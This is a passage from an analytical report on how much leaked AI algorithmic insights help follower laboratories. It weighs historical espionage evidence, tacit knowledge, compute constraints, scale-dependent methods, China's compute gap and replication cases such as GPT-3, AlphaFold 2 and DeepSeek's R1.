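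The size of the gain is uncertain, however. The simulation applies the average effect of a stolen item across all sectors to the very large inflow that electronics received. If items were worth less in sectors that were far behind, as the quarter-by-quarter estimates suggest, the simulation overstates the gain in electronics. The main estimate hardly changes when electronics is left out of the regression, but this shows only that other sectors benefited too.

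There is more direct evidence that the industry used what it stole. By 1970 East German specialists had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Output of microcomputers also rose along with the number of intelligence reports about them. But the government had decided to become a leader in computing, which would have increased both the spying and the production. The electronics industry was weak, but strong government support put it in a different position from a weak industry without such support.

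### Victims that lose more than thieves gain

More recent evidence is mainly about the victims. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American firms, 129 of them to benefit China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, relative to other firms in its industry. Failed attempts had no such effect, although for research spending the difference between successful and failed attempts was not statistically clear.

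Yet Chinese exports in the targeted industries fell at first and then recovered, for no net gain. The harm to a leader may therefore be a poor guide to the benefit to a follower. The thieves may still have gained, because exports don't include what Chinese firms sold at home. Chinese exports also rose after *failed* thefts, which suggests that something besides espionage affected them. And the data cover only thefts that were detected and made public.

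Kao and Tadepalli also found that victims lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research. They think stolen technology would soon have become obsolete anyway in industries where research moves quickly. If they are right, a stolen AI insight should also lose its value to the thief quickly.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

East Germany was copying the technology of the 1970s and 1980s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that even a capable follower gains far less from stolen designs. They reject the common assumption in their field that a rising power can use the advantage of backwardness to match its rivals' weapons quickly and cheaply.

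They argue that imitation beats innovation only if the imitator can easily acquire the industry and science needed to use foreign designs, and if the innovator's know-how spreads easily. Weapons have become more complex, which has made both conditions much less likely to hold. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so a follower that can make every component still has to get them to work together.

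They support this with two cases. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose all-big-gun design made older ones obsolete. Germany quickly built comparable ships despite significant obstacles. China, by contrast, struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with its own J-20, even though it had foreign investment, access to world trade and extensive cyber espionage. In an interview (Gady, 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to*), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on this type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

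The comparison is clever because Germany succeeded in difficult conditions and China struggled in favourable ones, but the countries differed as well as the technologies. Germany before the First World War was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China in the 1990s was much further behind the United States. Low absorptive capacity could explain much of China's difficulty even if fighters were no harder to copy than battleships. Japan supports the Gillis' argument better, since its shipbuilding industry was modest. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-built warships, and by 1912–13 it was commissioning two that surpassed their British counterparts in speed and tonnage.

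The Gillis had criticised Michael Horowitz for writing that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), which also contains the Gillis' reply. Horowitz had warned that military technology might become easier to steal as it drew more on commercial products. The Gillis argue that components are not the main problem, because a part designed for an American aircraft may cause unexpected trouble in a Chinese one, which the follower must solve itself.

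Another critique, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), points out that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which countries legally obtain advanced weapons. It adds that governments would hardly need export controls if complexity alone protected their secrets. The Gillis most often met the objection that a determined government can always find a way. They answered that some production skills take decades of experience, however much a government wants them.

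China's record supports a more moderate version of their argument. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, but notes that advanced technology remains difficult to copy. In *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, Cheung (2014) estimated that foreign technology and imitation had advanced key parts of the defence industry by one or two generations since the 1990s. China had also invested heavily in absorbing what it obtained. According to a 2006 assessment, about 50,000 people in some 400 centres were analysing and distributing scientific and technical information, mostly from open sources. Cheung thought the main bottleneck was precision manufacturing, because China could not build everything it understood.

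### Knowledge that documents leave out

The Gillis' argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may omit details, be out of date, or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. They may also leave out how to fit the parts together.

In the classic study, "The TEA Set" (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. Published descriptions of the laser were available, but he reported that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful laboratory had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and even that did not guarantee success. Scientists also couldn't tell whether they had learned enough until they switched on their own laser.

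These were capable physicists working from material that nobody was trying to hide. Collins's finding therefore supports the premise that using an insight takes skilled people, and suggests that they may also need to have worked with the right colleagues.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. Designers at American weapons laboratories told them that good judgement took years of work alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, some of this knowledge would disappear and their successors would have to reinvent it.

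The Soviet Union and Britain both had knowledge from the American atomic bomb project. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and British scientists had worked on the project during the war. The American project had taken about three years. The Soviet Union still needed about four years from the start of its full-scale programme in 1945 to its first test, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. A lack of tacit knowledge can't account for all of the delay, because both countries also had to build a new industry while recovering from a war. Both succeeded, so missing know-how can slow a follower without stopping it.

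China obtained some tacit knowledge through the people who had it. Cheung describes the collapse of the Soviet Union as a turning point, because economic chaos there gave China access to defence factories, their scientists and engineers, and documents. The resulting advances included fighter aircraft, missiles and radar.

### How much of this applies to AI

Copying software is much easier than copying a jet engine. A stolen file of training code is already a perfect copy, whereas someone who steals a drawing of a turbine blade still has to make the blade. But Gilli and Gilli report that software causes most of the delays in modern weapons, so writing it and making it work with everything else can be as hard as any engineering. A leaked training program may depend on the leader's chips, data formats and internal tools, in which case even an exact copy won't run on the follower's machines.

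AI developers can also tolerate more mistakes than jet engine makers can. The Gillis, replying to critics in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), note that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter's engine. An AI team can let most of its small experiments fail and try again the same day. If know-how comes from practice, an AI follower can probably acquire much of it faster than an engine maker can.

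Large training runs are a likely exception. The team has to keep thousands of chips working together and decide whether a sudden rise in the model's errors will pass or whether to stop and go back to an earlier saved version. Much of this judgement may be tacit, and a follower gets few chances to practise because each run is so expensive. Like Collins's physicists, a follower may not discover a misunderstanding until it tries the method at full scale.

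AI developers leave a more complete written trail than most craftsmen. Their experiment logs, code comments and internal messages record many of the failures and arguments behind a design. A thief who took all of these would get some of what a blueprint leaves out, but someone would still have to find the useful parts, and the Stasi employed a department to evaluate its material.

A follower with inexperienced staff should gain more from hiring a researcher than from stealing a document she wrote, because she can answer their questions.

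The East German results may not transfer directly. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists several differences from the present, including central planning, the trade embargo and the technology of spying. Speed is probably a bigger difference for AI. Glitz and Meyersson measured productivity over three years because they thought stolen information would take more than a year to have its full effect, and the 2017 paper did find a smaller effect over one year. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, an AI follower that absorbed secrets at East Germany's pace would often finish learning a method after the leader had stopped using it.

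## Why using an algorithmic insight takes compute

A follower that has a leaked insight and people who understand it may still lack the chips to use it. It needs compute to test whether the method works in its own system, to train a model with it, and to run the finished model for users.

### What a leak saves

A leak shortens the experiments, because the follower can skip approaches that the leader tried and abandoned. The follower still has to test the approach that worked, since a method's benefit depends on what else is in the system. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several well-known improvements to language models, first separately and then together. The separate results implied that the combination would cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9. A follower whose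 system already includes other improvements may therefore get much less from a leaked method than the leader did.

A method's settings matter too. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older procedure for adjusting a model during training, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD when they processed more than 128 examples at a time, but they cite work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap with Adam. A follower that learns of a method without its settings could get poor results and wrongly give up on it.

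Most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies behind the frontier, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI infers that copying has not removed the cost of experiments. That seems right, although the figures don't measure how much more these companies would have spent if they had had nobody to copy.

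Even an unusually efficient follower still needs a large training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on inferior chips, though some people doubt that figure. If it is correct, DeepSeek used about a tenth of the chip time but still needed the equivalent of 2,000 chips running day and night for eight weeks.

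A finished model needs compute every time someone uses it. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that AI ideas now spread so quickly that the advantage lies with whoever has the compute, talent and organisation to use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage because it had far more chips for using AI across the economy.

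Some insights make a model cheaper to run. Multi-query attention, for instance, lets parts of a transformer share stored information about the text so far. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the original tests it cut the time to generate each token (a word or piece of a word) from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Other insights raise the cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length improved them about as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run, but these models are substantially more expensive to run. A follower that copies such a method may end up with an excellent model that it can offer to only a few users.

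### Why a shared gain leaves the gap open

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI points out that a more efficient method helps followers make up for this gap only if they gain more from it than the leader does. If the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower 10, a method that doubles the value of both gives them the equivalent of 200 and 20.

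A leak of the leader's own secret is a slightly different case, because the leader already has the benefit. Before the leak, the leader has the equivalent of 200 units and the follower has 10, a twentyfold gap. The leak reduces the gap to tenfold again. It can remove the part of the lead that came from secrecy, but the leader still owns more chips.

Epoch AI adds that copying goes both ways. Researchers move in both directions between poorer and richer laboratories, and leaders read what followers publish. It also cites an economic finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but an effect of this size gives no reason to expect spillovers to offset a tenfold difference.

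None of this stops a follower from improving, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, training a model to any fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which they call the *access effect*. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let every developer get better performance from its existing budget, which they call the *performance effect*. The largest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and they usually have more capable models by the time others can afford it.

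If everyone's compute stays fixed and better algorithms triple its value each year, as they did historically, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches each level of capability about 25 months after the leader. If both also quadruple their compute every year, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a tenfold gap is less than one year's progress and the delay falls to about 11 months. In both cases, the follower keeps gaining abilities that only the leader used to have, but it never catches up.

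Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the best programs have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, further efficiency gains do little for it and followers catch up. But large companies have historically increased their spending on compute faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. They can also keep their best methods secret, which is the only one of these advantages that a leak removes.

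### Methods that work better at large scale

Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones, and the transformer is the best-studied example. Epoch AI's simple arithmetic leaves this out, because it assumes a method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a puzzle. An earlier estimate held that algorithms for training language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where this came from, they measured each improvement's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. In a very small model, all the improvements they tested came to a factor of only 7.9. Estimates from other studies, for better training data, better ways of splitting up text and a design called mixture of experts, brought the total to about 76. (A mixture-of-experts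 model uses only some of its parts for each token.)

They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, they put the advantage at about 77 times. Extrapolating to the much larger amounts used in 2023, they found that switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

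The other large scale-dependent gain was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Including the smaller improvements, the total gain was a factor of 3,360, which is less than 22,000 but far more than the same improvements achieve in a small model. For training runs about a million times smaller than those of 2023, algorithmic progress over a decade might have been only twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips.

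A twentyfold gain over a decade is about 35 per cent a year. The usual figure of a threefold gain each year therefore applies to laboratories that were also scaling up their compute, and it greatly overstates how much the smallest laboratories gained from algorithmic progress.

The factor of 352 is much less certain than the pattern. It comes from extending a trend in tiny models to models that used far more compute, so a small error in the trend's slope would change the factor a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any learning to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the comparison suggests. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out newer reinforcement learning methods, which may well be among the most valuable secrets now.

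Sanderson and colleagues tested other methods at two model sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, to need a larger model to be useful. Its compute-equivalent gain was 0.515 in the smaller model, meaning it roughly doubled the compute required, and 0.964 in the larger one, which is close to neutral. The gain from multi-query attention rose from 0.673 in the smaller model to 0.931 in the larger one.

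In these experiments, both methods did less harm as model size increased, but neither yet showed a benefit. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because both methods ended with a lower error than the unmodified model at the larger size, which should have given a gain of at least 1 under the study's own definition.

Three methods that Sanderson and colleagues expected to work at any scale helped both models. They include a better way to encode each token's position in a text and a step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. Together they produced a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline is real, insights of this sort favour poor laboratories.

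### How a leak can separate two followers

Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute, a strong follower has 100 and a weak follower has 10. A scale-dependent insight multiplies the value of 10 units by 4, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that gain by 1.5. This rate of increase is close to the slope between the 2017 and 2023 figures for the transformer. The table compares this insight with one that gives everyone a fourfold gain.

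| | Compute | Value with the fixed insight | Value with the scale-dependent insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Strong follower | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Weak follower | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Before the insight was discovered, the leader had a 10-fold lead over the strong follower. The lead is 90-fold (9,000 against 100) while only the leader has the insight, and 15-fold if it leaks to everyone. The leak therefore leaves the strong follower much better off than secrecy would, but further behind than before the discovery.

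The leak itself widens the strong follower's lead over the weak one from ten times to 15 times. The weak follower still ends up four times better off, which contradicts the claim that weak followers gain nothing from leaks. But it gains proportionally less than the strong one, whereas in Cohen and Levinthal's model the weakest firm gained the most in proportion.

If each year everyone's compute quadruples and better algorithms triple its value, a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress and a 15-fold gap about 13. One insight of this kind therefore sets the weak follower back only about two months relative to the strong one, though several in a row would set it back further.

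Scale also affects whether a follower can recognise an insight. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method with large benefits at scale may look modest in small tests, and that some methods might even make small models worse. Sparse attention made Sanderson's smaller model worse. A laboratory that can run only small experiments would have good reason to discard such a method. If a leak reveals that the leader uses it in its largest models, the laboratory learns something it could not have learned from its own experiments, but it is also the laboratory least able to use the information.

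*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale but suggests another possible reason. Researchers may have developed methods for large models because compute was growing. With less compute, they might have found methods that suit small models instead. If so, leaked methods probably favour large scale more than algorithms in general do, since they come from leaders, whose researchers choose and tune methods for very large systems.

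*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a more optimistic view. It models how "meek" models, those with much less compute, catch up with the frontier. Its results would not change if progress depended on scale, and secrecy would only slow the catch-up, as long as the field shares some progress. But these results hold "in the long run", by which time a leaked method may be obsolete.

### Making do with fewer chips

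A shortage of compute can also push followers to invent. Epoch AI gives two DeepSeek methods as examples. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the text so far, which reduces the memory the model needs. Group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, grades each answer against other answers to the same question, so training doesn't need a second large model to judge the first. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was.

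A poorer laboratory may also be more willing to try risky methods. If a leader's training run is many times larger, a method that fails wastes many times more compute, so leaders may prefer methods they trust.

Both arguments are plausible, but the record doesn't show an advantage for labs with little compute. Epoch AI points out that two labs with plenty of it, OpenAI and Google, developed modern transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models. And when DeepSeek publishes an efficient method, rivals with more compute can use it too.

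A laboratory that has spent years saving scarce compute probably has engineers who are good at getting a leaked method to run on few chips. Its compute would then go further than you would expect from counting its chips.

A follower can also rent chips after learning of an insight, so it needs money beforehand but not compute. Chinese developers rent on a large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, about a million of them through foreign cloud services.

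Such totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI work requires, and a colleague of its author reached 2.7 million by counting chips.

The Institute for Progress's figure and the count of 2.7 million both include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute at the time. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

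Governments can make renting compute harder. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced American chips to overseas data centres that provide significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It is too early to know how well the rule will work. Followers not subject to such controls can still rent freely, so compute is a much bigger barrier for a Chinese laboratory than for an equally poor one in a country such as France.

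### How far behind China is in compute

China's largest data centres are much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of the biggest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the site could support, then combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were inside.

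The Horinger data centre has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early that year.

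The gap between two countries may differ from the gap between two sites, because a country's chips are spread over many sites and companies can rent computing power abroad. But China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one bottleneck. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply, its output in 2028 would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's full report.

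Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these figures might suggest. The Institute for Progress, as ServerNews reports, estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI but that leading Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. On the same assumptions as before, with the value of compute growing twelvefold a year, a 16-fold gap should put China about 13 months behind. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to about a fourfold gap, so something seems to have made up for the rest of the difference in compute.

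The Institute for Progress names distillation as a key factor. Leaks, published methods and China's own research could also explain part of it. The calculation is crude because national compute totals don't show how much went into each country's best model, and the lag on benchmarks may differ from the lag in real work. But its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a follower's compute strictly determines its position.

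### A multiplier with a minimum

Analysts often write an AI system's capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. Under this equation, a better algorithm raises capability by the same percentage for every laboratory that has any compute, and by more in absolute terms for a laboratory that has more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this equation with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as T exceeds A. Past that point, a further insight does not raise capability until the laboratory has more compute.

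Most of the evidence suggests that algorithmic insights act more like a multiplier on whatever compute a laboratory has than like methods that work only with frontier amounts of it, though neither description fits fully. The smallest training runs became perhaps twenty times more efficient over a decade, which couldn't have happened if algorithms helped only at the frontier. But assuming the same multiplier for everyone overstates how much small laboratories gain, since the transformer saved far more compute in large models than in small ones. Some insights do require a minimum amount of compute. For example, if sparse attention worsens the largest model a laboratory can train, the laboratory has no use for it yet.

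Using a leaked insight therefore takes compute, but that doesn't mean only laboratories already rich in compute benefit. How much compute a follower needs depends on the insight and on whether the follower wants to improve its own models or match the leader's. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to use it ten times as efficiently to match the leader's models, and an insight the leader already uses can't provide that advantage.

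A follower that is short of chips can also keep a leaked insight until it gets more of them. For a Chinese laboratory waiting for new data centres, the shortage may only delay the benefit. The delay still makes the leak less valuable, because the method may become public in the meantime, and the laboratory would then have learned it anyway.

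## How AI followers have reproduced frontier advances

Followers have reproduced some of the biggest advances in AI, several within months. Each case is a natural test of the claim about strong followers, because every laboratory received much the same information at about the same time and only some managed to use it.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described the design of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in a May 2020 paper, but it kept the model's weights private and sold access to the model. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers built similar models.

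DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. Cottier estimated what the original and the copy required:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |

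Meta paid about an eighth as much for compute to develop OPT-175B as OpenAI did for GPT-3, partly because it came later. Its chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and other developers had released tools for training very large models. But having the published method doesn't seem to have reduced Meta's experimenting much. Trial runs and other preliminary work made up about three quarters of the compute bill for GPT-3, and nearly as large a share for OPT-175B. These shares are rough, since Cottier puts GPT-3's total cost between $15 million and $130 million.

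GPT-3 was also easier to copy than the 23 months suggest, because Meta spent only about 78 days of that time on the OPT-175B project.

Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips needed to match it. Cottier thinks both companies were slow to see how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the companies could easily assimilate and apply the idea but had trouble recognising its value.

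For most other developers, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, state laboratory, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after the paper. The developers that succeeded were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them working with universities or governments.

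Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because the team could have wasted almost none of it. With $10 million, about four people would have been enough if they had two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion parameters. These figures come from a simple model of how talent and compute trade off, so they are less reliable than the record of who succeeded. They suggest that a small team is enough if it has the money to make mistakes.

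Publication probably saved the strongest followers only a few months. Cottier estimated that without publication, another developer would have matched GPT-3's capabilities, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. When DeepMind unveiled it in late 2020, outsiders could see how accurate it was but had limited information about how it worked. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team still came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months.

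The best-known effort of this kind was RoseTTAFold, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. The group had much less compute than DeepMind but had been predicting protein structures for more than two decades. By Cohen and Levinthal's standard of prior related knowledge, it was one of the strongest followers in the world.

AlphaFold 2 also took far less compute to train than GPT-3. The case therefore shows only that a small, expert team can nearly match the frontier when the model takes relatively little compute to train.

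### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's Strawberry project led to o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI dates the preview version to September 2024 and the full model to 17 December. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it didn't publish the method and hid the full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. By that measure, R1 was 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of the o1 preview.

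DeepSeek took slightly longer to match the full o1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, its May 2025 update to R1 scores 142, about the same as the full o1 from five months earlier. Google DeepMind, which had far more compute than DeepSeek, had already overtaken o1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1's lead lasted a little over three months, less than a third as long as GPT-4's.

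Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. But DeepSeek still had substantial funds. Its often-quoted figure of $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the general model on which it built R1. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars.

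*How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that V3 was 9.8 months behind the frontier when it came out in December 2024, based on another index from the testing company that Raschka relies on. A month later, with the same staff and much the same chips, DeepSeek released R1 and was only about four months behind. The new method seems to explain most of the improvement. However, o1 had raised the frontier in one jump, so any model that beat the best systems from before September 2024 would have counted as no more than about four months behind, even if it fell well short of o1.

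In early 2024, months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. By December it also had a large base model, so it could add reasoning without first training a new one.

OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet followers reproduced o1 much sooner. The amount of information disclosed is evidently a poor predictor of how long copying will take. A follower's readiness and motivation may matter more.

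### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They found past affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

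Zegart and Johnston think many of DeepSeek's central contributors were more established than their counterparts at OpenAI, contrary to press reports of a team of untested young researchers. Their figures only partly support their view. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, fewer than the 338 of the median author credited on o1. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501, but it isn't fair to compare DeepSeek's core team with everyone who worked on o1.

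The R1 paper's contributor list is better evidence of prior knowledge. Four of its 18 core contributors had worked on all five earlier DeepSeek papers and were the only core contributors to one of them, so they already had experience with the problem when o1 appeared.

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution, covering 356 authors across seven papers. Of these, 53.5 per cent had only ever worked or studied in China, a share almost unchanged from the original study. But among the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, only ten had careers confined to China. Foreign experience was therefore more common in the core of the team than among the authors overall, and returning researchers may have brought back some of the team's know-how.

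The data are flawed because the author lists include business staff and data labellers, who made up about a quarter of the V3 paper's authors. Some of the career histories also appear to belong to other people with similar names, since they place DeepSeek authors at an American children's hospital and a drug company. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of researchers trained entirely in China could be higher.

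China can clearly train researchers who are able to reproduce a frontier advance. It's less clear how quickly another country could do the same, because DeepSeek recruited from universities and institutes that China had built up over decades. DeepSeek was less than two years old when o1 appeared, so whether it was "already strong" depends on whether we consider the age of the company or the very large pool of trained people it could hire from.

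DeepSeek became one of the world's leading laboratories in only two years, which weakens Cohen and Levinthal's doubt that firms can acquire absorptive capacity quickly by hiring. It did have time to practise, though, and published several models before R1.

### Followers that fell short

All these followers succeeded, which is largely why we know about them. A project that fails may never publish anything, and a company that leaves the field, as in Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout, produces no model to measure. To judge the claim about strong followers, we also need evidence about groups that read the same papers but failed to reproduce the advances.

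EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3. Its members had the published paper and helped create open tools for others, but they hadn't succeeded by the time of Cottier's study. Their largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier's estimate that four moderately experienced people could have replicated GPT-3 with $10 million suggests that EleutherAI lacked compute more than skill.

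Countries have also lagged behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Europe has strong universities and access to the same publications, yet Scientific American reports that it released three notable models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of that year's notable models, so even academic researchers with the necessary knowledge built few of them.

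However, a count of notable models does not show how many groups tried to reach the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The model did not reach the frontier, but its makers wanted something the public could inspect and own, so it would be unfair to call it a failed follower. Similarly, *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, of which only 23 outperformed every earlier open model. Many of the other 301 must have been small models that nobody expected to set a record.

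Money and chips have not guaranteed success for companies either. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024. Its planned successor, Llama 4 Behemoth, went so badly that Meta reportedly discussed abandoning it for a closed model, and the company then went on a hiring spree. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026. Four weeks earlier, Moonshot, a Chinese company with far less compute, had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind. Amazon may not have devoted much of its compute to Ergo, so we can't infer from this comparison what it could have done.

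xAI provides a clearer example of compute going less far than expected. Epoch AI has a speculative estimate that Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. GPT-5 appeared a month later and scored higher, 150 against 147, with about an eighth of the compute. Still, Grok 4 matched a model that OpenAI had released three months earlier, so xAI was a successful follower, if an expensive one.

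### The cases side by side

In the table, a follower counts as strong in research if it had people with a track record on the same kind of problem before it started. "Much compute" means roughly as much as the leader had for that kind of work. Times run from the leader's announcement or release unless the entry gives a lag at release.

| | Much compute | Little compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong research | DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in 7 months, and Google in about 18; Meta replicated GPT-3 in 23 months, was 71 days behind with Llama 3.1, then stalled; Google DeepMind overtook o1 in about 3 months; xAI matched OpenAI's o3 in 3 months; Amazon was 175 days behind with Ergo | Academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in 7 months; DeepSeek reproduced o1 in 4 to 5 months; Moonshot was 64 days behind with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
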